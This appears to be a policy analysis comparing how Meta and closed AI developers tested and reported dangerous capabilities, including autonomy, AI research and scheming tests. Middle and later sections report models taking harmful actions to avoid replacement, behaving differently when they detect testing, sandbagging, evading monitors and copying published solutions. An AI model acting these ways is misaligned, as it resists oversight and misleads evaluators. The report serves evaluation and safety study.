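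A better check is whether readers can find out what the company tested, how the model scored and what the score was compared with. Llama 4's card does not provide all three for any severe danger. It does less badly on everyday safety, where the Institute counted two pages each for Meta and Google. The page counts are much weaker evidence for ranking the three closed developers against one another.

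### Late and missing reports from closed developers

Closed developers did not always publish on time. OpenAI released GPT-4o's system card three months after the model, and people using the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had to rely on its model card until Google published a fuller technical report.

Meta published more promptly on its open models. The papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 came out in the same month as the models. Its longest delay was twenty days, for the closed model Muse Spark.

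A late report probably does less damage when the model is closed, because the developer can still act on problems that readers find. But users have no protection in the meantime, and outside researchers cannot challenge a launch decision until they see the evidence for it.

Some other companies published less than Meta. The Future of Life Institute found no model card for Grok 3, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and no safety evaluations in the launch announcement. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on its open-weight model R1 contained no safety evaluations either. Closed developers therefore did not always report thoroughly, and Llama 4's card looks thin mainly in comparison with those of the three leading closed developers.

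### Muse Spark

Meta's report on Muse Spark is more than 150 pages long, with about 55 on catastrophic risks. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, including tests for autonomy and scheming. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. It therefore treated the model without safeguards as "high risk" and judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for launch. Meta had published no comparable finding about a Llama model.

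The report also compares Muse Spark's scores with those of three closed rivals, and the table below shows a selection. Higher scores mean greater ability, except in the last row, where they mean greater honesty.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 49.7 | 49.5 | – | 46.9 |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 77.5 | – | 89.9 |
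| Cyber security knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 89.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Hacking exercises (CyBench) | 65.4 | – | 93.0 | – |
| Reproducing software flaws (CyberGym) | 43.5 | – | 66.6 | – |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |

Claude has no biology scores because it refused too many of the questions. For each of the two practical hacking tests, Meta gives only one rival score, which it copied from Anthropic's system card.

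Muse Spark was about level with its rivals in biology and in knowledge of cyber security, but well behind Claude at hacking, a gap that a knowledge test alone would not have shown. Meta gave this gap as a reason for rating the model's cyber risk "moderate or lower".

Meta also compared Muse Spark with three open models on the obstacles that usually stop a chemical or biological attack. One nearly matched Muse Spark, scoring lower on chemical threats (53.3 to 66.7), higher on biological threats (56.3 to 50.0), and the same on carrying out an operation (92.0). The other two scored far lower. This comparison is more useful for judging an open release than one with GPT-5.4, but Meta did not name the three models, so nobody else can repeat it or tell how widely available the strongest one is.

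Some of Muse Spark's best results apply only to the closed product and provide little evidence about the risk from a downloaded copy. For example, Meta's deployed system refused 98.0 per cent of requests in one set of hazardous biology prompts, compared with 75.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 59.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Meta's report still lacked tests of persuasion in general. Meta did test social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access, and Muse Spark scored 57.3, compared with 54.0 for the best of three Chinese open models. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no tests of wider manipulation in Meta's report or in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, a newer model than the one Meta had used for comparison. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had received its highest risk rating for persuasion.

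Anthropic and Google reported on whether their models could be used to manipulate people. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on two imagined campaigns, one to discourage voting and one to deepen political divisions, and concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction. In a Google study with human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at changing beliefs than a comparison without AI, but not by enough to reach the company's alert threshold.

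The Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers gave Meta D+ for risk assessment and the other three companies C+. The grades also reflect outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws. The reviewers noted that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models they graded, although the Institute's evidence lists early results from an outside laboratory trial for Google. Meta had run two such studies in 2024. The Institute had to take much of its information on Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google's report on the previous model, so by 2026 Meta's account was in some ways easier to follow than Google's.

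### Whether weaker models need less testing

The best defence of Meta's shorter reports is that its models were usually less capable than the leading closed ones. This defence is fairly convincing for Llama 2.

The case for accepting a lower standard of evidence from Meta is weaker for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta presented as a frontier model, able to compete with the best available. Meta mostly did not need that allowance, since its biological and cyber studies were substantial for the time. Its main omission was political persuasion, and there is no obvious reason to exempt a model from that testing when it writes about as well as its rivals.

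The defence is weakest for Llama 4. Meta reported in the model card that Llama 4 Maverick scored 69.8 on a set of difficult science questions, up from 49.0 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 43.4 on a programming test, up from 27.7. Meta had published cyber scores and the outcome of a biological study for Llama 3.1 405B, but published neither for Maverick, the more capable model. Llama 4 may still have been well behind o3 and Claude Opus 4, but the model card offers no evidence of this because it compares Llama 4 only with earlier Llama models.

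A model's low ability is also a poor reason to withhold results that a company already has. OpenAI published GPT-4o's scores of zero and 1 per cent on the harder hacking exercises, which were the best evidence that the model posed little cyber risk. Meta likewise reported in 2026 that Muse Spark scored zero on a test of complex cyber attacks.

A model's general standing also doesn't show how capable it is in each area of danger. Muse Spark was far behind Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking but still reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied, which a company looking only at hacking scores would have missed.

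## Tests of autonomy and AI research ability

Developers test what a model could do with nobody directing it, as well as how much it could help a person who wants to do harm through hacking or biology. Autonomy evaluations cover long tasks such as setting up a server, earning money or keeping a copy of the model running. AI research evaluations cover building AI systems, from repairing code to designing an experiment and training a new model. Developers also test whether a model schemes against its overseers.

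METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and described two of the dangers. A model that could copy itself between servers, manage the copies and earn enough to pay for them would no longer depend on its developer. A model that did research at an expert's level could speed up AI development. New abilities might then appear faster than a company could test for them, and the company might release a model without knowing what it could do.

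Publishing a model's weights makes self-copying harder to contain, because the developer cannot shut the copies down. It probably adds less to the danger of models doing AI research, which takes more computing power than most downloaders have. Meta does have that power, so testing a model's research ability would be as useful for judging the risks of using it inside the company as for judging the risks of releasing it.

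### From self-copying to AI research

OpenAI published the first well-known test of this kind in its GPT-4 system card in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, which connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. The testers examined whether this system, starting with a cloud computing account and a little money, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust, and they found it ineffective at these tasks. The result was preliminary because the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better in some relevant ways.

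A year later Anthropic tested Claude 3 on a small set of tasks representing steps towards self-copying. It decided beforehand what score would count as a warning, so readers could compare the result with that threshold rather than rely only on the company's opinion. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model, scored below the threshold but made partial progress on some tasks.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.0 models "self-proliferation" tasks, such as installing a language model on a new server. A pass-or-fail test gives a model that nearly finishes the same score as one that fails at once, so they divided each task into milestones and estimated how much help from a human expert the model would need to finish. The models reached many of the milestones but rarely completed a whole task. Phuong and colleagues found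 no strong dangerous abilities but reported early warning signs.

OpenAI's results for GPT-4o in August 2024 were similar. The model completed none of the self-copying tasks from start to finish in 100 trials, though it managed some of the steps. It also failed all ten selected machine learning tasks.

By 2025 closed developers were concentrating on AI research ability. In METR's comparison of policies, six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, listed this ability as a danger. Only Magic, a small company that builds coding models, listed self-copying by name.

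The Future of Life Institute set out which research tests each company ran that spring. OpenAI gave o3 five tests: interview questions for research engineers, two sets of software jobs, published AI papers to reproduce, and changes that OpenAI staff had made to its code. o3 succeeded on the last test 44 per cent of the time. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult software repairs, a data-cleaning task from METR and two internal sets of research problems. It also surveyed four staff researchers who had used the model, and none thought it could fully replace a junior colleague.

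Google used RE-Bench, a public set of research engineering tasks that Wijk and colleagues released in 2024. In each of its seven tasks, the model starts with a working but mediocre solution, such as a slow piece of code, and tries to improve it. The starting solution scores zero and a strong reference solution scores one. Wijk and colleagues also tested 61 human experts on the tasks. With two hours, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. A model could therefore look better or worse than an expert depending on the time limit.

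Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempts on RE-Bench came near the best expert solutions and sometimes beat them, while its average attempts were weaker. It concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the same conclusion about their models, but none of the three companies could still cite scores of zero as evidence.

Their tests for scheming differed more. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google ran five tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could get round oversight and seven of how well it understood its own situation, but did not measure whether it was inclined to scheme. Anthropic also looked for inclinations, including hidden goals, self-preservation and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI published results only from an outside group, Apollo Research.

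### What Meta published about Llama

Meta's main documents on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 contain no tests of self-copying, AI research ability or scheming. The Future of Life Institute also found no tests of AI research ability or scheming for Llama 4.

Meta's test of Llama 3 in a simulated ransomware attack comes closest to an exception. The model acted over many steps without human guidance, so its failure to break in is slight evidence that it was poor at long independent tasks in general. But Meta designed the exercise to measure hacking, and a model that is bad at hacking could still be good at renting a computer or training another model on it.

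Meta's February 2025 safety framework, published two months before Llama 4, helps explain the gap because it set thresholds only for cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta called these the most urgent catastrophic outcomes and said it wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present.

Meta's framework was limited to weapons and hacking, but it briefly said Meta would also take into account automated AI research, which could help people enhance a model's other abilities, and deception, which could make test results unreliable. An attacker who could use a model to improve that same model would be more dangerous than the model's initial test scores suggested. Meta therefore had a reason to measure research ability, but the Llama 4 card reports no such measurement.

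Of the other companies METR compared, only G42, based in Abu Dhabi, had a list much like Meta's. Besides the six that listed AI research, two more, Naver and xAI, covered loss of control more broadly. METR's comparison is dated December 2025, so Meta's policy still had this gap eight months after the release of Llama 4. A policy does not prove that a company ran good tests, but a company that sets no threshold for a danger has not committed to any response when a model reaches that level.

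### Whether the missing tests mattered

The best argument for Meta not running these tests is that its models would almost certainly have failed them. GPT-4 could not sustain itself in 2023, and Llama 2 was much weaker. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the leading closed models of mid-2024, but OpenAI's model from that period scored zero on self-copying in 100 trials. Meta's specialists had more to learn from studying hacking and biology, where the models could already do part of the work.

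A score of zero is still useful evidence. Readers who doubted OpenAI's low rating for GPT-4o could look at the 100 failed trials. Meta published no such scores for Llama 3.1, so anyone who doubted that it was safe in this respect had to reason from another company's model. Repeated tests also show how quickly an ability is growing. Meta first published scores in 2026, so nobody can use its reports to tell how far its models had come since 2023.

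Open weights add another reason to test. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 could complete individual steps but could not combine them in sequence, and better software around a model can help it do so. A closed developer can repeat its tests before adding such software, but anyone who had downloaded Llama could add it at any time. A record of which steps Llama could complete would have indicated how much help it needed.

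This argument is weaker for old models, because by the time someone has built much better tools, a more capable open model is usually available and there is little reason to attach the tools to Llama 2. Outsiders can also run the missing tests once the weights are public, though too late to affect the release.

The omission therefore mattered little in 2023. In 2024 readers missed a useful, though probably unsurprising, result. The omission is hardest to excuse for Llama 4, because by April 2025 the leading closed models were doing a substantial share of some research engineering tasks, and nobody could assume that a new model would score near zero. The cost of testing is a poor excuse as well, since RE-Bench and a similar test, MLE-bench, had both been public for months.

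### Meta's first thresholds

Meta added loss of control to its framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the term for AI systems that could have large effects on the world escaping human direction, with no realistic way for people to correct, confine or switch them off. Meta concentrated on testing models before release and monitoring them in use, two safeguards that many routes to disaster would have to get past, rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow.

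The assessment has two stages. Meta first checks for basic abilities, such as consistently completing software jobs that would take a professional two hours or more. Meta rates a model with none of these abilities as "moderate or lower" risk and need not add safeguards. A model with at least one goes on to harder tests, such as research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at Meta.

These thresholds still do not cover self-copying. Meta lists it, along with theft of a model's own weights and independent acquisition of money or computing power, as "emerging" dangers it cannot yet assess rigorously. Closed developers had been testing for some of these dangers since 2023, with rough but informative results.

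The chosen safeguards also suit a closed model better than an open one, but the framework describes loss of control as about equally likely with any type of deployment. That may be right for the danger that AI research will advance faster than a company's tests, which can arise inside the company. The claim is less convincing for a model that misbehaves in use, because a downloaded copy has only the monitoring its user provides.

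### One test from set-up to score

The clearest example of how Meta now measures research ability is MLE-bench. It uses past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a given problem. A contest might supply thousands of photographs of dogs, for instance, and ask entrants to identify the breeds. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes how the company ran 30 of these contests:

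1. The model receives a contest and a computer with one powerful AI chip. It can run commands, keep notes and check that its entry is in a valid format.
2. It has up to 24 hours to prepare the data, train its own model, look at the results and try again.
3. The tester compares its final entry with the results of the people who took part in the original contest. In a contest with fewer than 100 teams, an entry good enough for the top 40 per cent earns a bronze medal, the top 25 per cent a silver and the top 10 per cent a gold. Larger contests have similar rules.
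4. The overall score is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour.

Meta ran Muse Spark through the set four times. It scored 15.8 per cent, or 19 medals in 120 attempts. Meta had chosen 60 per cent, or 72 medals, as the level at which a model might have the engineering skill to automate important parts of AI research. Muse Spark also tended to stop early, submitting its final entry after just under four hours on average. Meta took this as a sign that the model could not yet manage long, open-ended work by itself.

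The table lists this score with three others from the same report. A higher number means greater ability in the first three rows, but in the last row it means the model took harmful actions more often.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning contests (MLE-bench) | 15.8 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| AI research problems (AIRS-Bench) | 64.8 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.5 |
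| Long tasks on a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 59.0 | 75.1 | 65.4 | 68.7 |
| Harmful actions under pressure (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

In Meta's MLE-bench results, the gap between Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 is too small to rank them, given the variation between runs. Meta's score for GPT-5.4 also differed from the 23.3 per cent that OpenAI had reported on the same contests, which Meta attributed to differences in the software around the model. That difference is larger than the gap between the two models.

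Claude and Gemini scored far higher, but when Meta's staff read the records, both models seemed in some contests to be recalling winning solutions, which people often post online. If so, their scores partly reflect memory rather than engineering skill. Meta had kept the contests out of some stages of Muse Spark's training and blocked internet access during the test. It did not estimate how many of its rivals' medals came from memory, so the true gap could be slightly or much smaller than the table suggests. All four models scored below 60 per cent.

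The 60 per cent figure appears in the report but not in the framework's section on loss of control, so readers cannot confirm that Meta chose it before seeing the score. Meta describes such figures as reference points that do not automatically determine a rating.

The AIRS-Bench results are less reassuring. The benchmark has 20 problems taken from recent research papers, with no starting code, and a score of 100 means matching the best published human result. Muse Spark had the lowest average, but it beat the best published result on five problems, the same number as each of its rivals. Meta stressed that these successes were inconsistent, because on two of the five problems Muse Spark beat the published result in fewer than half of its ten attempts. On a set of difficult software repairs that would take a professional more than an hour, Muse Spark scored 42.9 per cent, not far below the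 score of about 50 per cent that Meta regarded as showing the basic skill needed to automate research.

Meta concluded from these results that Muse Spark could not speed up AI development so much that the company's testing would fall behind. The evidence supports that conclusion for April 2026. Meta acknowledged that most of the tests are short, well-defined tasks, and that different software or more computing power could change the scores.

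### Testing for scheming

Muse Spark did worse on Agentic Misalignment, a test of its inclinations. The model works as an assistant with some freedom to act, and the tester records whether it does something harmful to achieve its goal or to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark did so 47.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's framework gives 50 per cent as an example of an acceptable maximum, and applies it only to models that have reached one of the basic ability levels. That is a loose limit, particularly when two rivals scored zero. Meta judged the behaviour acceptable but in need of monitoring.

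Meta also examined whether Muse Spark would deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, making it look safer than it was. The model could do so when told to. Meta found negligible evidence that it did so unprompted on the chemical and biological tests, where its scores were in line with its general ability. Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. Other tests measured the model's ability to act undetected by automated monitoring, which Meta judged to be limited.

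### Later Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, records that the new version solved 24 of the 42 difficult software repairs at least once. This exceeded the threshold of half, so Meta ran further tests before rating the risk. On AIRS-Bench the model scored 77.0, about the same as its rivals in April but below the newest rival models, which scored between 83 and 86. It beat expert results on seven of the 20 problems. Meta decided that Muse Spark 1.1 still could not carry out key research tasks reliably over a long period, and kept the rating at "moderate or lower".

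That judgement is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. The further tests Meta names are mostly public benchmarks of coding and research, rather than the work of its own senior engineers, which the framework gives as an example. The report's scorecard and its list of AI research tests both omit MLE-bench. The first Muse Spark had fallen furthest below Meta's threshold on that test, so a new score would have been one of the best ways to see how quickly the model's research ability was growing.

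The rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent. However, Meta also found that the model's outputs referred to being tested in about 79 per cent of the trials, and that the model's behaviour differed significantly between trials with and without such references. The new figure is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would act in a situation it treated as real.

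July's scores are a poor guide to the models Meta released in the autumn, because its models were improving quickly. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported on 2 September that Meta claimed significant gains in coding and in tasks the model carries out by itself. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated 12 October, introduced what the company called its most capable models.

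The open-weight Muse Spark Open followed Muse Wonder by three days. Meta promoted it for long tasks, complex software engineering and multi-step reasoning, the abilities that autonomy and AI research tests are meant to measure. Meta said the model had met the framework's thresholds for release, but the announcement contains no autonomy or AI research scores. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon.

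## How hard each company tried to bring out a model's full ability

Muse Spark won few medals in Meta's machine learning contests, and on average it stopped after about 4 of its 24 hours. It may have lacked the skill to do better, or different instructions and software might have kept it working and raised its score. Any low score on a dangerous capability evaluation leaves the same doubt, and after release someone may try harder than the tester did to bring out the model's ability.

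Meta's 2024 study of hackers shows how difficult it can be to tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a weak test. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that novices completed 22 per cent more stages of a simulated attack with Llama 3.1 405B than without it, and spent about nine minutes less on each stage. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer stages with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge. But Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the volunteers' results varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. It could easily have missed a modest benefit to novices.

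The study's design may also have biased the result in either direction. All the volunteers attempted a challenge without the model first, so they could apply what they had learned to the second challenge, which they attempted with the model. But the second session sometimes overlapped with their meetings, and some volunteers may have let the model finish long answers because they thought the observers wanted to see them.

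Testers can make a low score more convincing by removing the model's safeguards, giving it better tools, letting it try again, and comparing it with human experts. Meta did some of this for Llama 3.1, but unevenly. Wan and colleagues compared the model's scores with other models' scores rather than with human experts' scores.

### Testing without safeguards

A model may refuse a dangerous question that it could have answered. If the tester counts the refusal as a failure, the score mixes the model's ability with the strength of its safeguards.

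Most chatbots have two kinds of safeguard. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines certain requests, while filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can switch the filters off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with no safety filters running. Refusal training is harder to remove, so some developers train a "helpful-only" version of the model to answer everything.

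Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 in their phishing simulation, so that safety training would not hide what the models could do. They were less clear about whether they also used these versions in their other tests of whether Llama 3 could help an attacker.

| Test of Llama 3.1 | Safeguards | Help given to the model | Attempts or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated phishing | Helpful-only version | A profile of the simulated victim | 250 test cases per model |
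| Study of human hackers | No filters; refusal training not stated | A person who chose each step | One hour per challenge |
| Simulated ransomware attack | No filters; refusal training not stated | A computer on which to run commands | 85 runs |
| Attacks on small faulty programs | Ordinary chat version | No tools | Not stated |

"Not stated" here means only that Wan and colleagues did not report that detail for the test. Meta may still have dealt with the problem.

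OpenAI was clearer about its main biological test of GPT-4o, in which some participants used a version trained not to refuse. The Llama 4 card reports no scores for weapons or hacking, so readers have no results whose testing conditions they could question.

### The case for publishing results before and after safeguards

In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results from tests run both before and after safeguards are added. Testing beforehand estimates how much harm someone could do after getting round the safeguards, while testing afterwards shows how well the safeguards work.

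They set out what a company should do in each of four cases. If the model has no dangerous ability and refuses dangerous requests, either an open or a closed release is probably safe. If it has no dangerous ability but rarely refuses, the company can probably release it but needs better safeguards before building a more capable one. If it has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, it may be safe behind a closed developer's controls, but not with open weights. If it has dangerous abilities and often complies, the company should strengthen its safeguards before any release.

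Bowen and colleagues measured how often four closed models complied with unsafe chemistry requests and how accurate the models were. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they started from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. They rewrote these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o1 had similar ability, with accuracy between 70 and 75 per cent. But GPT-4o complied with about half the requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent, a difference that a test of ability alone would have missed.

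The exercise also shows how much a release decision depends on the level of accuracy a company considers too dangerous. If 60 per cent is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release. If anything up to 80 per cent is acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release. Bowen and colleagues offered these figures as illustrations and did not claim to settle whether any model was safe.

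For an open-weight model, test results from before safeguards are added matter more than results with safeguards, because people can remove the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues concluded that an open release is clearly unsafe if testing without safeguards finds dangerous abilities. Anyone who judges releases by marginal risk would first ask whether an equally capable model is already available. Results with safeguards are still useful to a business that wants to build a product on Llama and needs to know how the model will treat ordinary customers.

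One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety. If a model cannot help with a weapon even when it complies, its refusal rate hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues replied that testing refusals on a harmless model shows whether the methods used to make it refuse will be good enough for a dangerous one. Another objection is that a helpful-only version is itself a security risk, since someone might steal it. This is a serious concern for a closed developer, but much less so for a company about to publish the weights.

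#### The criticism of Meta

Meta reported that, for chemical and biological weapons, it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1 405B. Bowen and colleagues dismissed this disclosure as "a single vague statement" and complained that readers could not tell which version of the model Meta had tested, or how.

The charge is wrong about the method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Bowen and colleagues cite elsewhere in their paper, describes the six-hour planning exercise, the teams of two and the comparison group that had only the internet. Meta also gave the teams using Llama 3 more than a basic chatbot, adding web search, document retrieval and tools for running code.

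The complaint about which version Meta tested is stronger. A model that kept refusing would have wasted part of a team's six hours, and readers cannot tell how often that happened from the size of the teams or their choice of tools. Without the number of participants or their scores, readers also cannot judge how strong the result was.

Bowen and colleagues also found *CyberSecEval 3* inconsistent, because models that Meta had supposedly tested "without guardrails" kept refusing requests. They probably misunderstood the term. Wan and colleagues use "guardrails" for separate filters such as Llama Guard, and "helpful-only" for a model without refusal training, so a model without guardrails should still refuse some requests. The passage also comes from the paper's section on risks to businesses that build on Llama, where some tests measure whether the model will agree to do something harmful,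 and a refusal is a legitimate result in those tests.

The same ambiguity is a bigger problem in the ransomware test and the study of human hackers, which Meta used as evidence of what the model could do. If Llama refused to help during either, it would have looked less capable than it was. Meta could have resolved this by publishing the refusal rate for each test.

#### The criticism of closed developers

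Google did no better. Bowen and colleagues found that it tested for dangerous abilities only in versions of Gemini 1.5 that had safeguards. Google reported that the model refused more often than earlier ones, but not how often. It also let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, so some could have removed the safeguards that the test results partly depended on.

Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and did not report how the models performed with safeguards in place. Bowen and colleagues credited Anthropic with stating whether a model had crossed set thresholds, but considered this the minimum a company should publish. They thought OpenAI's report on o1 was the best example because it gave figures for the model with and without safeguards and explained the tests.

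Meta was not clearly behind all its closed rivals on this point in 2024. Its phishing test used a better-defined version of the model than Anthropic's weapons tests did, and its biological study was more informative than Bowen and colleagues acknowledged. But OpenAI set a higher standard than either company, and it published its o1 report only months after Meta released Llama 3.1.

### Tools and agent software

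A model on its own can only write text. To attack a computer, it needs software that runs its commands, returns the results and lets it decide what to do next. Good software can also help it plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes.

For the ransomware test, Wan and colleagues gave Llama 3 a computer with hacking tools and let it write commands based on what had happened so far. They did not try well-known ways of prompting a model to reason in steps or make a plan. They warned that an attacker who put more work into the prompts, fine-tuned the model or built better software around it might succeed where their version failed.

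Meta made the least effort to bring out Llama's full ability in the area where it did best. Llama 3.1 405B outscored every other model at attacking small faulty programs, and beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22 per cent. Wan and colleagues tested it with a plain prompt, without worked examples, tools or a chance to plan over several steps. They knew that Google researchers had got better results by adding tools and multi-step prompts, but left that for future work. The programs were also tiny compared with real software, so the score is weak evidence for or against Llama's ability to carry out real attacks.

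The methods that Wan and colleagues left out were already public when Meta released Llama 3.1, so the team could have used them.

### Repeated attempts

Models do not give the same answer every time. Suppose a model solves a hacking exercise with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

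A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of single attempts has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8^10). A tester who reports only the first attempt could therefore make a fairly capable model look weak.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 13% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |

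The middle row matters because of a rule Meta adopted in April 2026. If a model solves at least 75 per cent of any category of simple hacking exercises within ten attempts at each, Meta must test it on more realistic attacks, and treats it as "high risk" in the meantime. This trigger is more sensitive than 75 per cent suggests, because if every exercise were equally difficult, a model would reach it with a success rate of only about 13 per cent per attempt.

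Exercises vary in difficulty, so the formula works for a single exercise but not for the average of a whole set. Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of the Cybench hacking exercises on a first attempt. From that average, the formula predicts a score of almost 100 per cent within ten attempts, but Muse Spark scored 79.0 per cent after ten and only 82.2 per cent after 30. Extra attempts help only with exercises that a model can sometimes solve, and Muse Spark never solved seven of the 40.

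The number of attempts also affects how much a failure proves. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 405B model failed in all 23 attempts to break into the target of the ransomware test. A model that succeeded 12 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 23, and about a 72 per cent chance of breaking in at least once in ten attempts, so the count alone is not very reassuring. Wan and colleagues provide better evidence. They report 85 runs in total and explain that the model failed because it could not produce a working attack on any of the services it found.

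The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, so a model that succeeds once in ten tries is useful to them. Someone with little training who gets ten different sets of laboratory instructions may not know which is right. OpenAI's choice of ten attempts for GPT-4o's hacking exercises therefore made sense, but a best-of-ten score on biology questions could exaggerate how much the model would help a novice.

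### Comparing the model with experts

Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent on virology troubleshooting, which Meta reported was well above what virology experts had scored. Without that comparison, a reader might think the result was mediocre and take it as evidence that the model was safe.

Wan and colleagues mostly compared Llama 3 with other models. That shows whether a release adds much to what is available, but similar scores could mean that all the models are dangerous or that all are useless. OpenAI and Google also made some comparisons with humans, OpenAI for GPT-4o's political articles and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro's AI research.

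Meta published no such comparison in the Llama 4 card. It released some relevant figures more than a year later, when it included Llama 4 Maverick in the Muse Spark report for comparison. Maverick scored 26.1 per cent on virology troubleshooting, about half Muse Spark's score. It scored 85.9 per cent on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be misused. Meta noted that experts had scored about 60 per cent on a subset of those questions.

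These results show that Meta's open model, Llama 4, contained more knowledge than a reader might assume from a card with no scores. They do not show that it could help someone build a weapon, because leading models all do well on the knowledge test and answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory.

An uplift study can mislead if nobody attempts the task without the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes an early study that suggested chatbots could help undergraduates with dangerous biology. That study had no group using only the internet, so the students might have found the same information without a chatbot. Meta's two studies of Llama 3 included a group working without the model.

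### What Meta promised in 2026

Meta's framework of April 2026 goes much further than anything it had published about Llama. Meta typically tests a model before applying safeguards, and may train a helpful-only version. For tests in which the model acts over many steps, Meta promises software suited to the task and a generous allowance of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. The allowance should reach the model's limit or the point where more tokens stop improving the score. Staff will also read records of test runs to look for easily fixed failures.

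Some of these commitments are loose, because words such as "typically" and "may" let Meta skip steps and "generous" has no fixed meaning. But Meta also promised to describe its elicitation methods, the time and resources it spent, and the access it gave testers. The Muse Spark report is the first chance to check whether Meta kept that promise.

#### How Meta tested Muse Spark

The report is most thorough on hacking. Muse Spark worked on a computer with standard security tools and could install more. When its working memory filled up, the software summarised the earlier work so the model could continue, for a total of about a million tokens. Muse Spark had up to 24 hours for each attempt, though it found the vast majority of its solutions within five hours. Meta published graphs of how the score rose with more time and tokens. A few of the harder solutions needed much more than the rest, so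 low limits would have made the model look weaker.

Meta also disclosed choices that raised the scores. It let Muse Spark submit up to 100 answers for each exercise, as human contestants can in many competitions. Allowing only one answer would have lowered its first-attempt Cybench score by 5.6 percentage points.

Muse Spark's results were high enough to trigger further testing. It solved 84.4 per cent of Cybench's forensics exercises on the first attempt, above the 75 per cent that Meta allows within ten attempts. Irregular, an outside security firm, then had it try ten realistic attacks across several computers, 20 times each, and it completed none of them. Meta repeated the exercise with its own software and found no significant difference, so poor software is a less likely explanation for the failure.

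Meta also checked its software with CyberGym, a test of reproducing flaws in real programs. Anthropic had reported 66.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 using its own software, which it had not described in detail. Meta ran Claude with the software it had used for Muse Spark and got 72.2 per cent. Poor software should have lowered Claude's score, so Muse Spark's 43.5 per cent probably reflects a real difference in ability.

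#### Reading the records

Meta used an automated reviewer to check every successful hacking attempt by Muse Spark for signs of cheating, and people checked the attempts it flagged. They found a few cases in which the model had used published solutions, and marked those attempts as failures.

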